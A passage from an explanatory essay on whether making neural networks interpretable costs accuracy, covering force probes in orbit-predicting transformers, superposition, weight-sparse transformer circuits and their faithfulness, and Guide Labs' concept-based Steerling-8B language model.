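However, longer contexts gave lower errors, so the network with the more readable force predicted less accurately than the other. Liu and colleagues think that fitting a whole ellipse is more robust to noise, which makes sense. If the latest position is wrong by 0.01, repeating the last step makes the prediction wrong by about 0.02, whereas one bad point among 100 hardly changes a fitted curve.

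An ellipse is as short an explanation as a force law, and the probes recovered its parameters just as precisely. On this evidence, the networks are equally explainable but suit different explanations, so the results don't show that explainability reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues prefer the Newtonian network because they expect it to cope better with situations far outside its training data, but they present this as speculation. A simple test would be to give the planet a sudden push halfway round its orbit. Newton's method would need only two positions recorded after the push, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions would be wrong until most of the positions from before the push had dropped out of the context.

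### What a high force score proves

A short calculation weakens the case for forces inside the short-context network. Write r(t) for the planet's position at time t, v for its velocity, a for its acceleration and Δt for the time step. Over a short step,

r(t + Δt) ≈ r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt²

r(t − Δt) ≈ r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt²

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

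Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

In the data of Liu and colleagues, every planet orbits the same kind of star and the force equals the acceleration. Their time step is 0.2, so the force is approximately 25 times the next position, minus 50 times the current one, plus 25 times the previous one. For the circling planet described earlier, this gives a horizontal force of −0.997, while the true value is −1.

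The force is therefore almost exactly a weighted sum of the network's prediction and its two inputs, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. If some layer holds all three positions in a form the probe can read, the probe will find the components of the force however the network made its prediction, even if it had memorised a very fine table of next positions. Accurate prediction and readable inputs are enough to produce a score of 0.999 for the components, so the score doesn't show that the network calculates 1/r² and then uses it.

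The score for the force's strength is better evidence, because the strength is not a weighted sum of the components. But a linear probe on a layer with hundreds of non-linear units may recover many smooth functions of position, including ones with no role in physics. A control task with made-up functions would show how much better, if at all, the probe recovers the force.

The same calculation makes the long-context network's lower score harder to interpret. An error of 0.01 in the current position produces an error of 0.5 in the force, which is half the true force on the example orbit. The network may therefore predict very well and still not keep its last two positions precisely enough for the probe, particularly if it trained on noisy positions. The short-context network also has information about the ellipse, since two exact positions and a known star determine the whole orbit.

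In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) derive a more general link between prediction and probing. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on a linear probe's error has three parts: one proportional to the network's prediction error, one that depends on how strongly the physical quantity curves, and a small one for the time step. They treat a successful probe as evidence that a network has encoded the physics. But if low prediction error helps guarantee that success, the probe is not much use for telling two accurate networks apart.

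A probe can also succeed when a model's internal predictions are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a controller the true state of the cart and pole, and added noise only to the step that predicts the next state. Probes for the state kept an R² of 1 while the controller's performance fell. The researchers therefore recommend also running a model forward on its own predictions and checking whether its activations match those it produces from real observations.

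Intervening on a model's activations can further narrow down which method it uses. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) studied a transformer that predicts the motion of a mass on a spring, and considered three methods it might use. Correlational evidence supported all three, but interventions gave strong evidence for only the matrix exponential, which is exact for any time step. The other two are accurate only for short steps, and the steps in the data could last as long as a full oscillation.

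Liu and colleagues did not intervene on their networks, but they could change the activations that carry the force and check whether the predicted position moves by the amount Newton's law requires. With a longer time step, a probe could also start to distinguish the real force from a by-product of the prediction. At a step of 1 instead of 0.2, the weighted sum gives −0.92 for the circling planet, while the true acceleration is −1.

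### Missing physics or unused physics

Vafa and colleagues' transformer failed to learn forces from a few examples. It may have had no usable information about forces, or fine-tuning may have failed to use the information it had.

Internò and colleagues argue for the second reading. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force from its activations with a linear probe. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing accounts for part of the probe's accuracy. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the activations, but mass was not. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas those in the original training data had a wide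 range of masses. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on this narrow data erased physics the network had already learned.

Their result is good evidence that the activations contained information about the force, but weaker evidence that they encoded Newton's law. The force gets weaker with distance, so any distance information the probe could read would correlate with the force, and the probe's predictions were off by 24.5% on average. The formula they extracted from the probe contained 1/r² plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

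Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. On a simulated supernova, where the networks predicted badly, the frozen probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, apparently because the networks learned the task from scratch.

The experiments are compatible if they test different things. Vafa and colleagues showed that this transformer does not readily generalise from forces it is given to other forces. That matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a trained model for new science, even if the force can be read from the model's activations. But their result does not imply that the transformer lacked information about the force.

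*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives an example of structure that further training may or may not use. Park trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. A network trained on seven kinds of question developed a recognisable world map in its activations. Park then fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities to a considerable extent in the other tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. In a later test with pairs of tasks, mixtures that included distances tended to leave the new cities off the map, and a probe's errors in locating them were almost ten times as large. A single failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence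 about whether a network has a map, because the same network can pass or fail depending on the task used for fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues' small experiment with language models supports the same conclusion. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the rest poorly. All three had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so they presumably had Newton's law available but didn't apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models date from 2025.

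How a network is first trained also affects how easily it learns forces later. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit transformers of about the same size in nine ways, then fine-tuned each on 25 force values per orbit. On a scale where 1 means every predicted force points in the right direction, the ordinary version averaged 0.34 and the best averaged 0.54. The best version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and an extra loss term encouraged its activations to change in step with that movement. These figures come from a single seed.

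Another version, which calculated with the distances and relative motion between bodies, had less than half that version's error in predicted positions. Angular momentum should stay constant in a real orbit, but the more accurate version was worse at keeping it constant than a simpler network with three times its position error.

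## Language models with sparse and dense weights at the same loss

Researchers have also changed how language models are trained to make them easier to interpret, and have checked whether the models then predict worse. The main obstacle to interpreting an ordinary language model is that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. An investigator can learn very little from seeing that a neuron is active if it responds to dates, the names of fish and closing brackets.

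The usual explanation is **superposition**. A feature is a property of the input, such as being inside a quotation, and a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several of them. For example, a network could store three features in two numbers:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | −0.5 | 0.87 |
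| Bracket | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's own pair, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the text mentions only a fish, the total is 1 for fish and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The negative totals become zero, so all three readings are right. If the text mentions a fish and a date, the stored numbers add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for both features are 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most features of text. But no feature has a number to itself, so anyone who studies the numbers one at a time will find them confusing.

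On this account, an ordinary network approximates a much larger one in which each neuron has a single function. One could therefore try training the larger network directly.

### Single-feature neurons in a toy network

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that a network with enough neurons does not have to mix features. They generated inputs with 512 features, about eight active at a time, and compressed each input into 64 numbers with a fixed random mixture. A network with 1,024 neurons then had to recover the 512 original values. Because the researchers had defined the features themselves, they could check which ones each neuron responded to. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its response.

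Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one such neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that nearly qualified as single-feature. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Training can settle in many minima, points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and the learning rate influenced which one it reached.

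The single-feature neurons all had a negative bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its input before it switches on. The squeezing makes each neuron pick up stray input from other features. If the true signal is 1 and the stray input is at most 0.3, a bias of −0.3 removes all the stray input and leaves 0.7 of the signal, which the next layer can scale back up.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at about −1, which kept every neuron off, then let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until the neurons began to respond. Training now produced many single-feature neurons at every learning rate, and the loss was slightly lower than before.

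The researchers could work out the algorithm in the most monosemantic networks, including the role of the few remaining mixed neurons, which adjust the network's confidence in its answers. They could not work out what the most mixed networks were doing. This is a clear case of equal loss with unequal recoverability, but the networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas language probably has far more features than any model has neurons. Adding neurons requires more computation, and when Jermyn and colleagues tried a simple kind of sparsity to reduce the computation, the loss rose considerably.

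### Setting most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse transformer language models, similar to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the share, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They limited activations less strictly, keeping about one in four. They also gave each model an ordinary dense table of which word piece tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to store this information.

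OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, while a neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections. With so few connections, it is hard for a neuron to serve many unrelated functions or for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

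For each task, they then searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. They gave every node an on–off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that carry information between layers. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data. An automatic procedure adjusts the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low, until it finds a circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

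The measure of interpretability is the number of edges (nonzero weights between the remaining nodes), averaged over the tasks. Unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, it gives no guarantee about a model's accuracy.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a comparable loss on its training task of predicting code. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

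Counting edges gives the sparse models some advantage. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, because all its weights are nonzero, while a sparse model might have ten. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on small models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, though it may explain why the factor was as large as 16.

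### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
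3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks by attending almost evenly to the text so far. If the average is above a cut-off, a later head makes the model predict two closing brackets.

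An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list and close it with one bracket. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a short flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

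Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The first also occurred in the full model, with nothing removed, and closely followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. Their explanation correctly predicted a surprising failure on inputs unlike those in the task, which is strong evidence for it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may calculate the same average, but they could also make the same mistake through a different mechanism.

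The short description of this circuit leaves out a lot. The six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit also has another 59 attention channels and neurons, with 1,217 connections, that the description omits. The researchers removed some parts by hand because they seemed to duplicate others, and scaled up the rest to compensate.

A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is only partly understood. When the code defines a variable called `current` as a set, one attention head copies the name to the place where the set appears. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

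### The price of equal loss

The sparse and dense models have the same loss but differ in size and in how much computation they need. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Most of its weights are zero, but current chips gain little from this because they are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to make these sparse models more efficient, but never as efficient as dense ones.

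Whether making a model easier to read reduces its accuracy depends on what the researchers keep constant. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, enlarging the network made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. The larger network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. Getting smaller circuits at the same loss therefore takes more computation. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

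But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons can pass on a signal for any given word piece.

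They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to measure how easy single neurons are to explain. It read passages that strongly activated a neuron, described what they had in common, and used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to each of 20 new passages. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
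| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Extra neurons alone made little difference to the scores, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. Across 35 models, the researchers found that the loss falls slowly as layers get wider or are allowed more active neurons. By their formula, keeping the loss constant while cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. That increase is modest, but all the models had only five layers, and the formula may not hold for much larger ones.

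Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to demonstrate superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which responded to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The dense neurons were hard to interpret because a readable layer had been compressed into fewer neurons, as the theory predicts. This does not show that every dense language model is a compressed version of a readable one.

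### Whether a small circuit is an understood one

A circuit can be small and easy to follow without being what the model uses. Drori tested this by pruning models to find circuits for a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model would have learned this from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of continuing with "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

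Pruning can create behaviour that the full model lacks, because removing some parts changes the combined effect of the rest. Suppose four parts of a model push an answer by +3, −3, +2 and −2. They cancel in the full model, but a circuit with only the first and third pushes the answer by +5. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find combinations like this for many tasks.

Drori also found circuits that followed the wrong rule. In a prompt such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because the pronoun refers to Leo. The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always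 gave the wrong pronoun, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time.

Some nodes even changed their meaning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

These results do not carry over directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero. This gave smaller circuits than freezing the nodes at their average, but Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The prediction about long lists also avoids the problem, because the researchers confirmed it on the full model. The factor of 16 is more open to doubt, because it depends on automatic pruning for all 20 tasks and nobody has checked most of those circuits by hand.

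Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes the values they had on some other input. If the nodes are irrelevant, this should make no difference, but in early experiments the test was much harder to pass than one that freezes nodes at their average. A comment on Drori's post proposes another test, in which an opponent chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove in order to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depended on a lucky combination of removals would probably fail this test.

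### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally handles, rather than on chosen tasks.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for recognising those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of the text did not count. In the strictest version of the test, a weight passed only if its rule worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

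| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights the researchers sampled. In the sparse models, about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss passed. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights seemed to deal with one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

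Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories, but the researchers did not match them on loss. The test also favors sparse models, because a dense model can spread a task over thousands of weights whose individual effects are tiny and hard to separate from noise. Together, those weights may still form an orderly mechanism. Kumar and colleagues faced the same objection when they judged the skull networks by single neurons.

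Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some may follow rules too complicated for the short programs the researchers allowed. A successful rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that success rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models being studied stayed the same.

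### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

Because sparse models take so much compute, their main use may be to explain dense models that already exist. To try this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connected the two with what they call bridges. Each bridge is a pair of translators placed before an attention or neuron layer. One turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training encourages the models to be interchangeable, so that a computation can start in one and finish in the other. For example, if the first two layers of the dense model process some code and a bridge translates the result, the last two layers of the sparse model should give nearly the same prediction as the dense model would have.

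The researchers used the bridges to edit the dense model. They gave it a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse channel for quote type to "single", and translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second edit had a weaker effect, making the model treat a line beginning with `return` more like one beginning with `while`.

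These edits show that the dense model uses information about the type of mark, stored roughly where the bridge indicates. The dense model may still find or copy this information by different steps from the sparse model. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

Comparing the two kinds of circuit directly is also difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than by chance. The lists of each circuit's ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule can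 put the same heads on both lists. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties randomly.

Dense models may also be less tangled than early searches suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier researchers had usually looked at a layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activations together. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked at the neurons before this mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

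This adds to Mahale's evidence that circuits depend on how researchers search for them. It does not cancel the factor of 16, because Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse and dense models the same way, and Arora and colleagues counted neurons rather than connections.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite a dense model's weights in a sparse form after training. The method looks for two sparse matrices whose product is close to the original matrix, and treats the units between them as the parts of a circuit. For example, suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and every output is the average of all the inputs. Written as one matrix, the layer has 10,000 nonzero weights. If the inputs first feed into a single intermediate unit, which then feeds all the outputs, 200 weights are enough.

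These circuits needed fewer connections than those from the competing methods to match the original model equally closely, and the method used less than 1% as much data. It worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and, after some further training, on all 48 attention and neuron matrices of the smallest GPT-2.

If the approach works for whole large models, then part of the difference between sparse and dense models comes from how people write down the weights, and the compute needed to train a sparse model from scratch will matter less. Someone would still have to work out what each intermediate unit represents, though designers can partly avoid this step by building a language model on a fixed list of concepts.

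## A language model built on a fixed list of concepts

The start-up Guide Labs chose the concepts for explaining its language model before training it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The model scores every word piece it might write by adding up contributions, some of which come from named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing".

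Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that this works. In June 2026 it announced Clarity, a platform that runs on the model. Guide Labs staff did most of the published tests. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) describes running the model at the Japanese IT company Classmethod and finding no independent benchmarks as of March 2026.

### One list for every training run

Rudin used the Rashomon set (all models with close to the best loss) to argue that a short model is often as good as a complicated one. Madsen and colleagues instead use it to argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a trained network describes an arbitrary member of the set, because accidents such as the random seed determine which of many equally good networks training produces. They cite Brunet and colleagues (2022), who found that the same feature could count for a prediction in one model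 and against it in another that was almost equally accurate.

They solve this by fixing the list of concepts before training starts, along with how contributions add up and what a missing word means. Networks from different runs will still have different weights, but people can ask the same questions about all of them.

This solves part of the problem. Two analysts who study the same network will read off the same contributions, whereas Mahale's analysts could extract very different circuits from one model. But networks trained from different seeds could still attribute the same sentence to different concepts on the list. Training several copies and comparing them would show how often this happens, but Madsen and colleagues report no such test. The arbitrariness of the network also matters less than they suggest, because someone refused a loan by a bank wants to know how the bank's model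 works, even if another run would have produced a different one.

### From documents to concepts

The researchers built the list automatically. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and the language model Mistral Small tagged each passage with phrases describing its topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics. A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts, passage by passage.

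The labels indicate that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. During training, the model estimates how active each concept is at every hidden word, and combines the estimates for each concept into a probability that it occurs at least once. With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three words, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. If the concept is labelled as present, training pushes this probability towards 1.

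### A score as a sum of 161 parts

An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state, from which it calculates a score for every word piece. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before this last step. The module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and e is the remainder. Each concept has a fixed vector, which the module multiplies by the concept's activation. In the finished model, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones count at any position. The last step is linear, so the score is the sum of 160 concept contributions and the remainder's. A concept contributes

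activation × (concept vector · word piece's weights)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Morishige ran the model on "Python is a popular programming language". At the word "popular", a concept whose main words were "popular" and "famous" had an activation of 0.98. The model could see the word, so it was recognizing it, not predicting it. Suppose the concept's vector and the weights for "popular" multiply to 1, and the word's total score is 10, with every contribution positive. The concept then contributes 0.98 points. According to Madsen and colleagues, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions on average. At that average, the 160 concepts would contribute 8.76 of the 10 points and the remainder 1.24.

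A second kind of attribution shows which words in the prompt mattered. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, but Steerling-8B learns by restoring random tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol. It therefore learns that the mask symbol stands for missing information. This lets an investigator compare a word with the mask symbol, whereas a blank might confuse an ordinary model.

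The researchers move from the mask to the real word in small steps and add up the effects on the score. The model has trained only on the two ends of this path, never on a mixture of the mask and "dog", although the researchers write that it has trained on the states along the path.

The system can also retrieve training passages that resemble an output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused it.

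### What the concepts cost

Researchers at Guide Labs trained pairs of models with the same transformer and data, one with the concept module and one without, to measure how much the module reduces accuracy. They did this at three sizes, and the accuracy curves almost overlapped (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*).

Madsen and colleagues fitted curves to the loss of many more models. Ten times as much computation lowered the loss of ordinary next-token models by about 13% and that of their concept versions by about 15%. For gap-filling models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. The researchers call the concept versions' extra loss a small, fixed offset, but these figures suggest that it shrinks with scale. Their explanation is that the module affects small models most, since it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest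 model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

However, ordinary and concept models can be compared directly only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, where their training budgets overlap. Madsen and colleagues write of three orders of magnitude of computation, but that range is not covered by both kinds of model. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, and nobody trained an ordinary version of it. The curve for small concept models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), but this does not show what an ordinary model would have achieved.

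Comparisons with other companies' models are looser still:

| Model | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The other models used different data and 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. Some of the gap probably has other causes. Late in the main training run, the researchers hid too many words at once, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The data also contained little mathematics or code. A shorter second stage of training repaired much of this damage.

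### Testing the names and the edits

To test the names, the researchers showed nine people lists of words for 100 concepts, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, other participants' names 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

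The names therefore suit the word lists, but a well-named concept can still be assigned to the wrong passage. Mistral Small rated the labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. It also rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept's vector favours in the trained model, and the average was 3.77. Mistral Small had written the names itself, so ratings from a different judge would be more convincing, although human raters gave slightly higher ratings than Mistral Small on small samples from the earlier stages.

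Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text. If the correct answers came from the same automatic labels, the score measures how closely the detections match the labelling model's output more than how accurate they are.

Editing a concept's activation inside the module changes each score by exactly the amount in the formula, provided that the other parts stay fixed. The company's steering tests are more demanding. They add the concept's vector to the hidden state in earlier layers, where later layers can react to it. Mistral Small scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read, across 72 random concepts:

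| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After second stage, vector added | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the vector worked slightly better than asking for the concept, but the text read worse. About a third of the concepts, apparently the rarer ones, stayed inactive at every strength. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to respond to these edits by activating the concept and using its typical words. The higher scores therefore show that the model learned to follow edits, but are weaker evidence of what the concept does when nobody edits it.

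Morishige found that, after a prompt about renting an apartment, strengthening a concept for landlord and tenant law changed the topic of the text from location to eviction. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words.

Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. When Madsen and colleagues simply subtracted the publishing concept, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract it only from the scores of words it favours.

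### An exact sum and an unexplained computation

The sum is exact whatever the concepts are. For example, 14 is 5 + 6 with a remainder of 3, or 1 + 2 with a remainder of 11. Similarly, the model's remainder adds back everything the concepts leave out, so the unedited model gives the same scores as it would with the module bypassed. The concepts shape the model only during training, when the researchers randomly suppress the remainder and reward the model for predicting the labels.

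Removing the remainder would force everything through the concepts, but a 1.5-billion-parameter test model did worse without one. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing gives 25%. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Ismail and colleagues, whose published design had no remainder. The results may differ because the later design compresses the unnamed concepts' vectors to save memory. Guide Labs also found that removing the remainder from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had little effect on several benchmarks, so the remainder may matter mainly while a model is learning.

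The unnamed concepts are a bigger gap in the explanation. In Morishige's sentence, named concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token, and unnamed ones for most of the rest. In the example with a score of 10, the named concepts would contribute one or two points and the unnamed ones seven or eight. This estimate is rough because it combines an average over many texts with a measurement on one sentence.

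Guide Labs replies that people can interpret the unnamed concepts too. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes interpreting them from the words that their vectors make more likely. But that means explaining the model after training, which the fixed list was supposed to avoid. Training with another random seed could also produce a different set of unnamed concepts, so the Rashomon argument applies to what seems to be the larger part of each score.

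simulus, in *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output. The post warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the named concepts causing its decisions. The formula partly answers this, since named concepts do affect the scores by the stated amounts. It does not show that they determine which word wins.

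A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for it. To discourage this, they trained partly with the true labels in place of the model's own activations.

A list of topics is also bound to miss things. To complete "36 + 59 =", a concept for arithmetic can make numbers in general more likely, but something else has to make 95 more likely than 96. Madsen and colleagues accept that their list mostly describes what passages are about, and they expect later lists to grow and adapt.

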